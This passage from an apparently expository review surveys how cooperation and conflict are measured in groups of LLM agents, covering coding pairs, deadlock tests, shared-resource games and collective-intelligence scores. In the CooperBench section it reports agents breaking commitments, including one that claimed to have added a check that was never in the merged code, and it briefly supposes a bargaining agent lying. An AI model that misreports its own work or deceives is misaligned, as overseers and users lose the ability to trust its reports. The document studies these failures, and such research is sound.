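Repeated steps were the most common failure, at 15.7%. A mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action accounted for 13.2%, and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%. The 14 rates add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all recorded failures, not of runs. The rates also don't separate harm one agent does to another from an agent's own mistakes. An agent can repeat its own steps, and Cemri and colleagues classify repetition as a flaw in system design instead of a failure between agents. Counting cases of interference would require going back to the logs to check who repeated whose work.

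Khan adds that overwritten data is largely missing from such taxonomies because the usual benchmarks rarely make agents compete for the same data. A low count of overwrites may therefore reflect the choice of tasks.

Frequent failures are not always the most harmful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same taxonomy to successful and failed runs of another system, and reports that verification failures strongly predict failure of the whole task. The same comparison would also show whether duplicated work does any harm beyond wasting time.

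### Comparing a group with one agent

A single agent also repeats steps and overwrites its own work, so a raw count of these steps in a group overstates how much its members interfere with one another. Suppose two agents duplicate or undo 12 of their 60 steps, and one agent doing the same job duplicates or undoes 5 of its 50. The rates are 20% and 10%, so working as a pair is associated with a rate 10 percentage points higher.

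*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared success rates in this way for coding agents. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task has two features to add to the same program. The researchers confirmed that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution that passes all the tests. However, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict in 77.3% of tasks.

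Two copies of a model each received one feature to implement and worked on separate copies of the program. They could message each other at any time. Software then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features, and the task counted as a success only if all the tests passed. In the comparison condition, one agent implemented both features. The table gives the number of successful tasks.

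| Model | One agent | Two agents | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 0.60 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | 0.68 |

*Retention* is the fraction of a single agent's performance that remains when two agents share the work, adjusted for task difficulty. The weakest model had the highest retention, probably because its performance was already low when it worked alone. The performance gap between one agent and two was largest on tasks of medium difficulty.

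Across all five models, pairs had 46% fewer successes than single agents. Khatua and colleagues report a loss of 41% after adjusting for difficulty and 30% in their abstract, so the size of the loss depends on the averaging method. Pairs did worse even though each agent could take up to 100 actions, which gave a pair up to twice as many as a single agent. All five models date from 2025, and the loss may be smaller with newer ones.

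On 46 of the tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent adds another feature that has to pass its tests, the rate would fall somewhat even without interference. If the features succeeded or failed independently, a rate of 68.6% for two agents would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The observed rates are lower, which suggests that agents interfered with one another more as the group grew, although 46 tasks is a small sample.

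Some of the performance gap between one agent and two comes from a failure to share information, which belongs on the cooperation axis, rather than from interference. The single agent knows both features, whereas each member of a pair knows only its own unless its partner explains the other.

Messages between agents reduced overlapping edits but did not raise the final success rate. With ordinary merging, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 13.9% of tasks without messages and 20.4% with them. After software also repaired simple merge conflicts, the rate was 27.9% in both conditions. In one failed task, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what parameter values their code should use.

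Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes:

- In 42%, an agent had heard what its partner was doing but worked as if the partner were not doing it.
- In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the merged program did not contain the check.
- In 26%, communication itself broke down, for example because an agent never answered a direct question.

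Early planning was associated with fewer merge conflicts. They occurred in 29.4% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn and in 51.5% of other runs. The difference was significant at seven of eight difficulty levels, so easier tasks are unlikely to fully explain it.

Testing each agent's version before merging would give a cleaner measure of interference. If both versions pass their own tests and the merged program fails, the combination caused the failure. If one version fails before merging, the agent that wrote it may have been unable to do the work. An investigator could then report the share of tasks in which both versions passed but the merged program failed.

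### Measuring competition for something finite

Agents can also harm one another without touching the same files, by using up or holding a resource they all need. The resource may be computing time, a budget of tokens (the units of text that a model processes), the requests allowed per minute, or a lock that lets only one agent edit a file at a time.

Suppose ten agents have one job each and can choose between two servers. The slow server finishes any job in 10 minutes, however many agents use it. The fast server takes as many minutes as it has jobs, so one job takes 1 minute and ten jobs take 10 minutes each. If $n$ agents choose the fast server, the total time in agent-minutes is

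$$T(n) = n^2 + 10(10-n)$$

The total is lowest, at 75, when five agents use each server. But an agent that optimizes only for its own job never does worse by choosing the fast server, so all ten may end up there, which raises the total to 100.

The *price of anarchy* is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Here it is $100/75 \approx 1.33$. For a benefit such as money earned, it is the highest possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that the group loses nothing when each agent pursues its own interest.

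Inequality is a separate matter. A common measure is the *Gini coefficient*:

$$G = \frac{1}{2n^2\bar{x}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lvert x_i-x_j\rvert$$

where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the agents' shares, $\bar{x}$ is their average, and the sums compare every agent with every other. The coefficient is 0 when all shares are equal and close to 1 when one member of a large group has everything. When all ten agents crowd onto the fast server, each spends 10 minutes and the coefficient is 0. In the best arrangement, five agents spend 5 minutes and five spend 10, which gives 0.17. Nobody is worse off than before, but the times are less equal. An unequal division is therefore weak evidence of harm unless the investigator also knows what the alternatives were.

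*Waiting time* is how long an agent waits for a resource after requesting it. In a *deadlock*, each agent holds something that another needs, so none can proceed and the wait never ends. An average over completed requests leaves out these cases, so the results should list the *deadlock rate*, the share of runs that end in deadlock, separately.

Computer scientists illustrate deadlock with the dining philosophers problem. Several philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on the same side at once, every philosopher holds one fork and waits forever for another.

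*DPBench* (2026) describes tests in which language models play the dining philosophers and act simultaneously. With five at the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90.0% of runs and Llama 4 Maverick in 76.7%, while agents that acted at random deadlocked in only 13.3%. The models had no way to coordinate on different actions, because each faced the same situation and had to commit before it learned anything about the others. Random agents made different choices by chance. Copies of a model may coordinate well when they should all do the same thing, but in this test acting alike leads to deadlock.

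Deadlock fell sharply with several rounds of communication, with prompts that broke the symmetry or set an order for taking forks, and with larger groups. With ten philosophers, the rates were 10.0% for Gemini, 16.7% for Llama and zero for random agents. Deadlock requires every philosopher to hold exactly one fork, and a larger group has more ways to avoid that. The usual demonstration uses five philosophers, a number small enough to make deadlock especially likely, so the rate at one table size is a poor guide to the rate at another.

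A low deadlock rate alone does not show good coordination either, because philosophers who never reach for a fork avoid deadlock but don't eat. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026) reports that agents could also get a high score from the environment in runs where none of them ate. Evaluations therefore need to report the number of meals alongside both the score and the deadlock rate. In the paper's tests with five philosophers, Qwen3-14B deadlocked in 87 to 90% of runs both with and without additional reinforcement learning, while four closed models and Mistral-Small 24B each deadlocked in less than 54%.

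Preventing collisions also uses resources. In Khan's tests, locking shared data before agents worked on it multiplied token use by up to 1.6 for GPT-4o and 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A method that let agents proceed and rejected work based on outdated data increased token use by about 8% on one type of task. A group whose agents never collide may still use extra tokens to prevent collisions, so the comparison with a single agent should include those tokens.

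### Experiments with a shared stock

A shared stock that regrows, such as fish in a lake, creates lasting competition. Each agent gains from taking more now, but the group loses if it takes so much that the stock cannot recover. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim and used it to test 15 language models on fishing, grazing and pollution scenarios. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that even the best of these models, which are now several generations old, sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

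*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) extended GovSim to study leaders. In the main experiments, eight agents harvested from a shared stock of up to 100 units over six cycles. Each agent chose its harvest privately. The remaining stock was then multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3, capped at 100, and the agents discussed the result. The run ended early if the stock fell too low.

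Some groups had no leader and some had a fixed one. In others, four candidates proposed harvest policies each cycle and the remaining agents voted. The researchers gave each leader an altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive character. Across 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more than leaderless groups and survived 128.6% longer.

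The published rules make it possible to calculate how far each group fell short of the best joint plan. Leaving $x$ units in the lake costs the group $x$ now and returns $\min(100, \rho x)$ in the next cycle, where $\rho$ is the random growth factor. The expected gain is largest when $x = 100/\sqrt{5} \approx 45$, and is then about 38 units per cycle. A planner who knew that the game would end after six cycles would leave 45 units after each of the first five harvests and take everything in the last. The expected total is

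$$100 + 5 \times 38.2 = 291$$

The table shows results for GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful. The last column divides 291 by the actual harvest. This ratio resembles the price of anarchy, but it uses the agents' observed play, which may not be an equilibrium.

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived | Equality | Best plan ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 | 2.5 |
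| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.6 |
| Fixed, all characters | 167 | 3.8 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 | 1.3 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 | 2.9 |

Higher equality scores mean more equal harvests, the reverse of the Gini coefficient. On these figures, elections did better than an average fixed leader but worse than a fixed prosocial one. Elections may help mainly by reducing the risk of being stuck with a bad leader, as Faulkner and colleagues suggest.

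The comparison with leaderless groups is less clear because those groups had only neutral agents, whereas every group with elections had four candidates with assigned characters, at least one of them prosocial. Altruistic leaders sometimes took only about 3 units per cycle, roughly half of a sustainable share. Some of the benefit could therefore come from adding restrained members, regardless of who won the vote. A fairer control would keep the same four characters and remove only the election.

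Equality scores can also mislead here. With twenty GPT-4.1 agents, leaderless groups had an equality score of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for groups with elections. But every leaderless group destroyed the stock in the first cycle, while the groups with elections lasted 5.6 cycles on average.

### Miscoordination and conflict

None of these measures identifies the cause of the harm. An agent may overfish because it wants more than its share, or because it wrongly expects the others to take very little. Hammond and colleagues use separate terms for harm from these two causes. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a clear objective but fail to act together to achieve it. *Conflict* occurs when agents have partly different objectives and the outcome could be better for one of them without being worse for another.

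The copies that bargain over a used machine have goals that match only in form. Hammond and colleagues call such goals *symmetric*, and use *identical* for goals like those of teammates who win or lose together. Because the copies' goals are not identical, a failure between them is not miscoordination.

Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model on American driving conventions, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they move left. Both models had the goal of clearing a path, but the pair failed to do so in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

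Hammond and colleagues define conflict differently from Queller and Strassmann. If the bargaining agents settle on 70 dollars, neither client could do better without the other doing worse, so Hammond and colleagues would not call the outcome conflict. The biologists would still call it potential conflict, because the agents had opposed interests in the price. If the talks collapse although both clients wanted a deal, Hammond and colleagues would call the result conflict, even if a misunderstanding caused it. Their term therefore covers wasteful results among agents with different goals, whether or not the difference in goals caused the waste.

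Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents controlled by a single organisation can still pursue individually sensible objectives that add up to a poor result. For example, a company might reward one agent for closing customer complaints quickly and another for keeping refunds low.

### The identical-goals rerun

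An experiment can separate the two kinds of harm more directly than a definition can:

1. Run the collective as usual and measure the harm.
2. Give every agent the same goal, stated as an outcome for the whole group. Keep the models, tools, information, budgets and rules for messages unchanged.
3. Check that the agents act on the new goal. In the collective-risk game described earlier, Grok 4.20 went on contributing heavily after a prompt specified that only its own payoff counted.
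4. Repeat both versions several times and compare the average harm.

If the harm persists when the agents are given identical goals, it is interference. If it disappears, the difference in goals probably caused it, unless the new wording also made the agents more careful or more talkative.

With the two servers, ten self-interested agents may use 100 agent-minutes, 25 more than necessary. If all ten instead want the lowest total time but cannot communicate, so that each picks a server at random, the expected total is 77.5 agent-minutes. By this comparison, 2.5 of the 25 wasted minutes come from interference and 22.5 from differing goals.

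However, the agents might not pick at random. If they are copies of one model and all reason their way to the same server, the total is still 100, whichever server it is. The waste persisted with identical goals, so the agents interfere with one another. But this doesn't prove that self-interest was harmless in the first run, because self-interest would have produced the same crowding even among agents that could coordinate. To test this, the investigator can do a third run with the original goals and let the agents agree on a plan first. Any waste that remains is more likely to come from their goals.

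The rerun would also clarify the coding experiment, in which Khatua and colleagues gave each agent the goal of getting its own feature into the merged program. The features were compatible and a failed merge counted as a failure for both agents, so neither gained from the other's failure. Even so, an agent might have protected its own feature at its partner's expense. The rerun would test this by telling both agents to deliver both features, as long as each still started with the description of only one. Most of the failures would probably persist, because Khatua and colleagues attributed them mainly to mistaken expectations and unkept promises.

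In the shared lake example, every agent would instead aim to maximize the group's total harvest. If the agents still emptied the lake, they would evidently have misjudged how fast the fish population grows or what the other agents planned to do. Correlations between the agents' payoffs could reveal opposed interests before any agent fished, but not whether those interests caused the fish population to collapse.

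### Whether interference belongs on the conflict axis

The argument for putting interference on the conflict axis is that it does harm, whatever the motive. Queller and Strassmann's 2016 definition of an organism requires that very few interactions among the parts do harm, and a deleted file is lost whether the agent acted out of rivalry or by accident. Leaving interference out could also produce absurd results. Copies of a model that constantly help one another but also constantly overwrite one another's work would be classed as an organism, with high cooperation and low conflict, because neither axis would measure the overwriting.

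The case against relies on the 2018 definition of conflict, which requires opposed interests and so excludes damage that benefits none of the parts. In autoimmune disease, for example, immune cells attack healthy tissue and may do serious damage, but they gain no evolutionary advantage because they share the body's genes. Most people would describe the patient as a sick organism, not as a society with internal rivals.

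Interference and competition are also likely to respond to different remedies. A rule about who edits which file can end interference, because every agent is better off if all follow it. When agents compete, one that gains from breaking a rule needs another reason to follow it. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others. They warn that conflict may get worse, because more capable agents can also pursue selfish aims more effectively. A single score for harm could therefore stay level while harm from interference fell and harm from competition rose.

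The objection about who gains seems right about what conflict means, but the objection about effects seems right about organisms. Interference therefore needs its own score, separate from the conflict axis, and a collective should count as highly organismal only if both are low. Where nobody has run the identical-goals test, the harm should be recorded as unclassified, which would currently apply to the losses in the coding, dining-philosopher and shared-stock experiments.

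## Collective-intelligence factors

A count of shared facts or overwritten files measures one kind of help or harm. Researchers can also give a group many different tasks and look for a single number that predicts how well it does on all of them. Psychologists have tried this with people since 2010, and researchers have now repeated it with AI agents. Both found such a number, but it may depend more on the members' ability than on how well they cooperate.

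### How to extract the factor

The method comes from intelligence testing. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor called *g*. The *collective-intelligence factor*, or *c*, is the equivalent for groups. To extract it, researchers:

1. Give many groups the same set of varied tasks.
2. Standardise the scores on each task, so that a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average group.
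3. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tasks across the groups.
4. Find the weighted combination of tasks that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. This is the first factor.
5. Score each group by its weighted average:

$$c_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_{ij}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is group $j$'s standardised score on task $i$, and the weight $w_i$ reflects how closely that task follows the factor.

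Papers usually report the share of variance that the first factor accounts for. In the simplest version of the method, if every pair of $k$ tasks has the same correlation $r$, that share is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

With five tasks, the first factor explains 20% of the variance even if the tasks are unrelated, so a figure of 40% is only twice that baseline. The share also depends on the number of tasks. If every pair of tasks has a correlation of 0.28, the share is 42% with five tasks but 35% with ten.

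### Findings in people

Anita Woolley and colleagues introduced the factor in 2010, in two studies of 192 groups of three to five people. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* reports that their factor accounted for 43–44% of the variance and predicted performance on a further task, with a correlation of 0.52 for computerised checkers and 0.28 for architectural design. Groups scored higher if their members took more equal turns in conversation and were better at reading other people's emotions.

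The collective-intelligence factor seemed to depend little on members' own intelligence. Rowe, Hattie and Munro, in *High-performing teams* (2024), note that in the original work it correlated only 0.15 with members' average IQ and 0.19 with the highest IQ in the group. The factor also appeared in groups that used only text chat. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, it accounted for 49% of the variance in groups that met face to face and 41% in groups that met online.

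The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How a group worked together predicted its score best, followed by members' skill and the group's composition.

Other researchers dispute both the number of factors and their independence from individual ability. Rowe, Hattie and Munro object that the 2021 analysis included only studies that used one set of online tasks, and that most of the published studies it left out reached different conclusions. In their own study of 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the data better than one. These factors resembled the division of individual intelligence into acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems. However, 29 groups is a very small sample for choosing between factor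 models.

Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) also moved away from the simplest version of the theory in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*. In their analysis of 1,356 groups, the best model was a hierarchy with three factors, which they interpret as collective memory, attention and reasoning. It fitted especially well in groups whose members had had time to learn to work together. The model allows for a general factor above these three, so it mostly refines the original claim.

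The dispute over whether *c* reflects members' own ability matters more for measuring cooperation. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) found an average correlation of 0.26 between the factor and performance on other group tasks across 857 groups, but many of the studies had not controlled for members' own intelligence. In the study of 85 students, individual and collective measures predicted grades on group assignments about equally well, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.47. Another team found that members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. If that is right, *c* mostly reflects members' individual general intelligence, *g*.

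### Findings in AI agents

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups*, ran the same kind of study on 108 groups of three, five or eight agents. Across the groups, they used eight language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B, all now several generations old. Some groups were copies of one model, and others mixed several.

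Each agent first answered a question alone. It then saw the latest answers of the agents it was connected to and could revise its own. After two or three rounds, the group submitted its most common answer or, for code and writing, the answer most similar to the others. Every agent was connected to every other, all were connected to one central agent, or the connections were random. The five tasks were answering knowledge questions, solving mathematics problems, finding legal chess moves, writing short programs, and writing sentences that contain given concepts.

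Agent groups' scores on the five tasks had an average correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.28 in human groups. The first factor accounted for 66.3% of the variance, compared with 43% in human groups, and the second for 18.7%. The first factor's shares add little information beyond the correlations, since the formula above gives 64% for five tasks with a correlation of 0.55 and 42% for 0.28. The first factor is larger in agents because agent groups that did well on one task were more likely than human groups to do well on the others.

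The correlations varied considerably around the average. The correlation was 0.86 between knowledge and coding scores, but only 0.09 between chess and writing scores. A chi-squared test rejected an exact fit to a single factor, although the comparative fit index (CFI) was high at 0.967.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the factor predicts performance on new tasks. They left out each task in turn, calculated the factor from the other four, and correlated it with scores on the omitted task. The correlation exceeded 0.8 for three tasks and was around 0.5 for the other two. They also predicted the factor from a group's models and connections without running the group. When they added this prediction to two programs that design agent networks, performance on unseen tasks rose by an average of 4.6%.

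### Ability or cooperation

A common factor would appear even if the agents never interacted. If the members of 108 groups answered alone and then voted, groups of strong models would do better than groups of weak models on most tasks, so scores would correlate across tasks. The factor would then measure only the quality of the models.

The published scores suggest that ability accounts for much of the factor. Zhou and colleagues scaled the factor to have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, as in an IQ test. The table shows scores for fully connected groups of identical copies after two rounds.

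| Model | Three copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 53 | 66 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70 | 75 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 74 | 73 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 78 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82 | 85 |
| GPT-4o mini | 107 | 110 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 112 | 114 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 117 | 120 |

These groups used the same procedure and network, so they differed only in the model and the number of copies. Changing the model moved the score of a three-agent group by up to 64 points, more than four standard deviations. Five copies of Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest model when tested alone, formed the highest-scoring of the 108 groups.

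Zhou and colleagues conclude that collaboration matters more than ability. In their analysis, the best predictor was *skill congruence*, the correlation within a group between each agent's ability when tested alone and its number of connections. It is high when the strongest agents have the most connections. Skill congruence accounted for over half of the total importance of all predictors, and average ability accounted for 37%.

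Skill congruence is therefore calculated partly from ability and without observing what the agents do, so an investigator could calculate it before the agents exchange any messages. Studies of people measure some parts of collaboration directly, such as how evenly members take turns speaking. Zhou and colleagues replace this measure with how evenly the connections are distributed.

The measure is also undefined in 38 of the 108 groups, because every agent in a full network has the same number of connections and a correlation requires variation. These 38 include every group of identical copies, and average ability differs most between those groups. An analysis that left out the 38 groups would understate the importance of ability.

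However, the arrangement of the agents also has its own effect. Zhou and colleagues took sets of five different models and placed each model in turn at the centre of a star. Changing the central model changed the score by 14 to 22 points, depending on the set. In another comparison, a group scored 108.4 and cost 3.13 yuan to run, while a differently connected group with a stronger member scored 98.8 and cost 5.49 yuan. The central agent probably matters because the outer agents in a star see only its answer. Its answers spread to the others and win the vote, so a weak central agent spreads more mistakes than a strong one.

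Evidence from a very different setting also counts against explaining group performance by ability alone. Ji, Hyun and Chen (2026), in *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI*, simulated 25 wildfire missions with up to 50 agents, including drones, helicopters and firefighters. They built a hierarchy for each mission, with some managers dividing up work that agents could do simultaneously and others ordering dependent steps. Hierarchies designed by people scored 64% higher on average than four earlier methods. Performance also did not rise steadily with the size of the language model.

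The collective-intelligence factor seems to mix members' ability with how well the group is organised. To isolate cooperation, an investigator must hold ability constant, which requires a baseline.

### Collaboration gain

*Collective intelligence in teams* distinguishes work on the *c* factor from a second tradition in research on human teams, which it calls *synergy*. Researchers in this tradition study whether a group does better than its members could working separately. With AI agents, the comparison also has to account for computation, since five agents can use more of it than one.

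Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a measure called *collaboration gain*:

$$\Gamma = \frac{\Phi_M}{\Phi_S}$$

$\Phi_M$ is the group's performance, and $\Phi_S$ is the best a single agent can achieve with the same total budget. If a group solves 60% of tasks and a single agent with the same budget solves 50%, $\Gamma$ is $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$. A value of 1 means the group has no advantage. Fan and colleagues call a $\Gamma$ above 1 synergy, a term they use more loosely than information theory does. They attribute values of 1 or less either to redundancy, where agents repeat one another's reasoning, or to interference.

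The single agent has to use its budget well, or the comparison will make the group look better than it is. It might think for longer, check its work, or try several times and choose the best answer. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes a choice between scaling up one agent and scaling out to many. The more a single agent improves with extra computation, the harder it is for a group to beat.

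*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind. The current version covers 260 combinations of task, model and type of group, and nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tools and prompts were the same throughout, and a group had the same maximum total number of steps as a single agent. The table shows values of $\Gamma$ calculated from the average results, using the measured single agent in place of the best possible one.

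| Task | Agents that do not communicate | Agents with a coordinator | Agents that discuss freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 1.57 | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| Web research | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Office tasks | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

On two further benchmarks, one for software repair and one for command-line work, groups performed between 19% worse and 2% better than a single agent. These tests used only 20 problems per combination.

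The first column is the most useful for measuring cooperation because its agents worked separately, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In financial analysis, these agents did 57% better than a single agent, about 70% of the gain that groups with a coordinator achieved. Most of the benefit therefore came from several agents searching in parallel rather than from communication between them.

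In planning tasks, groups that discussed freely did almost twice as well as agents that did not communicate, but much worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues found that a single agent could craft an item in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. Groups with a coordinator assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, although neither job needed its own agent. The members may have helped one another a good deal, but mainly with problems created by dividing the work.

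Whether a group shows a gain therefore depends on the baseline. A single agent is the right baseline for deciding whether to use a group at all, but the same agents working separately are a better one for measuring how much they help one another. Even that baseline is imperfect here because nobody selected the best of the separate answers, so part of a coordinator's apparent benefit could come just from choosing between answers.

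The budgets may not have been fully equal either. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps, but measured an overhead of 58% for agents that did not communicate and 285% for groups with a coordinator. Some of the gain in financial analysis could therefore come from extra computation.

Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent's accuracy exceeds about 45%. This threshold is rough, because the statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in new data. The model did, however, identify the best type of group in 87% of new cases. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that such rules come from tests without a user, and argues that when agents serve users, the burden of proof is on the multi-agent design.

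### A ladder of baselines

He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, set a stricter test. They measure a group's token use by the number of independent agents, $n$, that the same tokens would pay for, and compare the group with three baselines:

- **Level 1:** the group is more accurate than one agent.
- **Level 2:** it is more accurate than a majority vote among $n$ independent agents.
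- **Level 3:** it exceeds *pass@n*, the probability that at least one of $n$ independent agents is right.

If an independent agent answers question $x$ correctly with probability $p_x$, then

$$\text{pass@}n = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-p_x)^n\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over questions. For example, six agents that are each right 20% of the time have a 74% chance of including at least one correct answer, even though a vote would usually fail. No method of choosing among the independent answers can do better than this, because it cannot select a correct answer that nobody gave. A group that exceeds pass@n must therefore have produced some of its correct answers through interaction.

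The table shows results for groups of four Qwen3.8-27B agents. GPQA-Diamond consists of hard science questions that every agent sees in full. HiddenBench, described earlier, divides the decisive facts among the agents. DocSweep spreads the answer over more documents than one agent can read.

| Task and method | Accuracy | Budget in agents | Pass@n | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, shared message board | 0.909 | 4.2 | 0.948 | 0 |
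| GPQA-Diamond, debate | 0.899 | 4.2 | 0.948 | 0 |
| HiddenBench, shared message board | 0.369 | 8.6 | 0.700 | 2 |
| HiddenBench, debate | 0.688 | 8.8 | 0.703 | 2 |
| HiddenBench, forwarding private facts | 0.959 | 6.2 | 0.649 | 3 |
| DocSweep, agents organise themselves | 0.200 | 4.9 | 0.174 | 2 |
| DocSweep, assigned readers and a combiner | 0.930 | 4.6 | 0.171 | 3 |

When every agent had the same information, discussion did not help. He and colleagues tested three existing methods on six such benchmarks with a smaller model, and none beat a vote with the same budget. A message adds little if the reader already has the evidence, and a confident majority can overrule the one agent that is right. The large gains came when agents pooled private facts and when they divided up reading that no agent could finish alone.

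The result for forwarding facts should also be compared with a single agent that has all the facts, because the independent agents each lacked some and were bound to do badly. With an equal budget, that single agent scored 0.942, only slightly below the group's 0.959, which makes $\Gamma$ about 1.02. The agents helped one another a great deal, but mostly to overcome the way the researchers had divided the facts.

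In another experiment on HiddenBench, each agent had the right to read one message and could transfer that right to another agent. In about a third of runs, one agent collected enough rights to see every fact. Accuracy rose from 49.6% without transfers to 67.7% with them. But the group used as many tokens as 21 independent agents, with about two thirds of the tokens going to coordination, so its accuracy stayed below pass@n. A group can therefore fail an equal-budget test even when its members help one another. Smaller Qwen models and two models from other developers rarely or never organised themselves this way.

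He and colleagues also trained groups on their own successful work, and the results show that agents' individual ability and their cooperation can change separately. On a set of planning puzzles, the group's accuracy rose from 61% to 95% over four rounds of training, while a single agent's rose from 42% to 77%, so much of the group's improvement came from more capable members. On a set of hidden-profile tasks, the first round of training did not make agents more accurate alone, but their group's score rose by 0.177 on tasks they could already solve alone. The hidden-profile result is much better evidence of improved cooperation.

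### A society of two million agents

All the groups described so far had a procedure that made their members exchange answers. By contrast, the more than two million agents on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, decide for themselves what to read and whether to reply. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted problems there through agents that looked like ordinary members.

The hardest test used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems. Only 0.19% of the posts received a comment with the correct answer, and 0.14% of the discussions as a whole reached it. Working alone, GPT-5.2 scored 7.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 15.7%.

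The single models had to answer every question, but agents on MoltBook could ignore them, and 98.4% of the posts received no comments. This gap is therefore not evidence that two million agents reason worse together than apart. On the 35 questions that received comments, the society answered 8.6% correctly, compared with 14.3% and 20.0% for the two single models. This comparison is fairer, but with so few questions, one answer changes a score by almost 3 percentage points.

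Two easier tests helped to locate the problem. In one, the facts for a school mathematics problem were spread over several comments. Other agents ignored 93 of the 103 posts, but when agents did try to solve a problem, they got it right in 11 of 12 attempts. In the other, agents only had to read the last number in a discussion and post the next one. Of 50 posts, 35 received no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies continued the sequence correctly.

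The agents were evidently able to combine information but seldom tried. MoltBook's low scores are therefore evidence of little cooperation rather than of conflict. Some replies were spam or off topic, but leaving a post unanswered does not harm anyone.

### What a gain implies about each axis

Interaction can change a group's performance in three ways. Let $H$ be what members gain from one another's help, $D$ the damage they do to one another's work, and $K$ the cost of coordination, such as tokens spent on messages. Compared with the same agents working apart on the same budget, the group's net gain is

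$$G = H - D - K$$

Suppose two groups each solve 50 tasks, the same number as their members would solve apart. In the first, the agents ignore one another, so all three terms are zero. In the second, sharing facts leads to 20 extra solutions, overwriting files destroys 15, and messaging uses computation that would have solved another 5. Both groups have a collaboration gain of zero, although they belong in different regions of the plane. Any single scale that subtracts harm from help has this weakness.

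A positive gain sets a minimum on how much the agents helped one another, because damage and coordination costs can only reduce the gain. If a group completes 10 more tasks than its members do working apart, the help was worth at least 10 tasks, provided that the separate agents could also choose among their answers. The group may still have a serious conflict that a larger amount of help conceals. If the gain is negative, damage and coordination costs together must be at least as large as the loss, but the members may still have helped one another. The loss counts as conflict only if the agents' goals differed and that difference caused it.

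These measures also define benefit as success on the collective's task, so they cannot detect opposed interests between members. The two bargaining agents could get a perfect score for their clients' total gain even if one had lied to the other throughout. A high collaboration gain can therefore count as evidence on the cooperation axis, but measuring conflict requires scoring each agent separately.

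## Measures of information integration

Measures of information integration estimate how much of a group's behaviour an observer could predict from the agents one at a time, and how much could be predicted only by considering them together. They need only a record of what each agent did and when, whereas collaboration gain requires a task with a score because it compares what a group achieves with what its members could achieve apart. Researchers developed most measures of information integration to study systems such as brains and flocks of birds, and have recently applied them to language-model agents.

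### Mutual information and its parts

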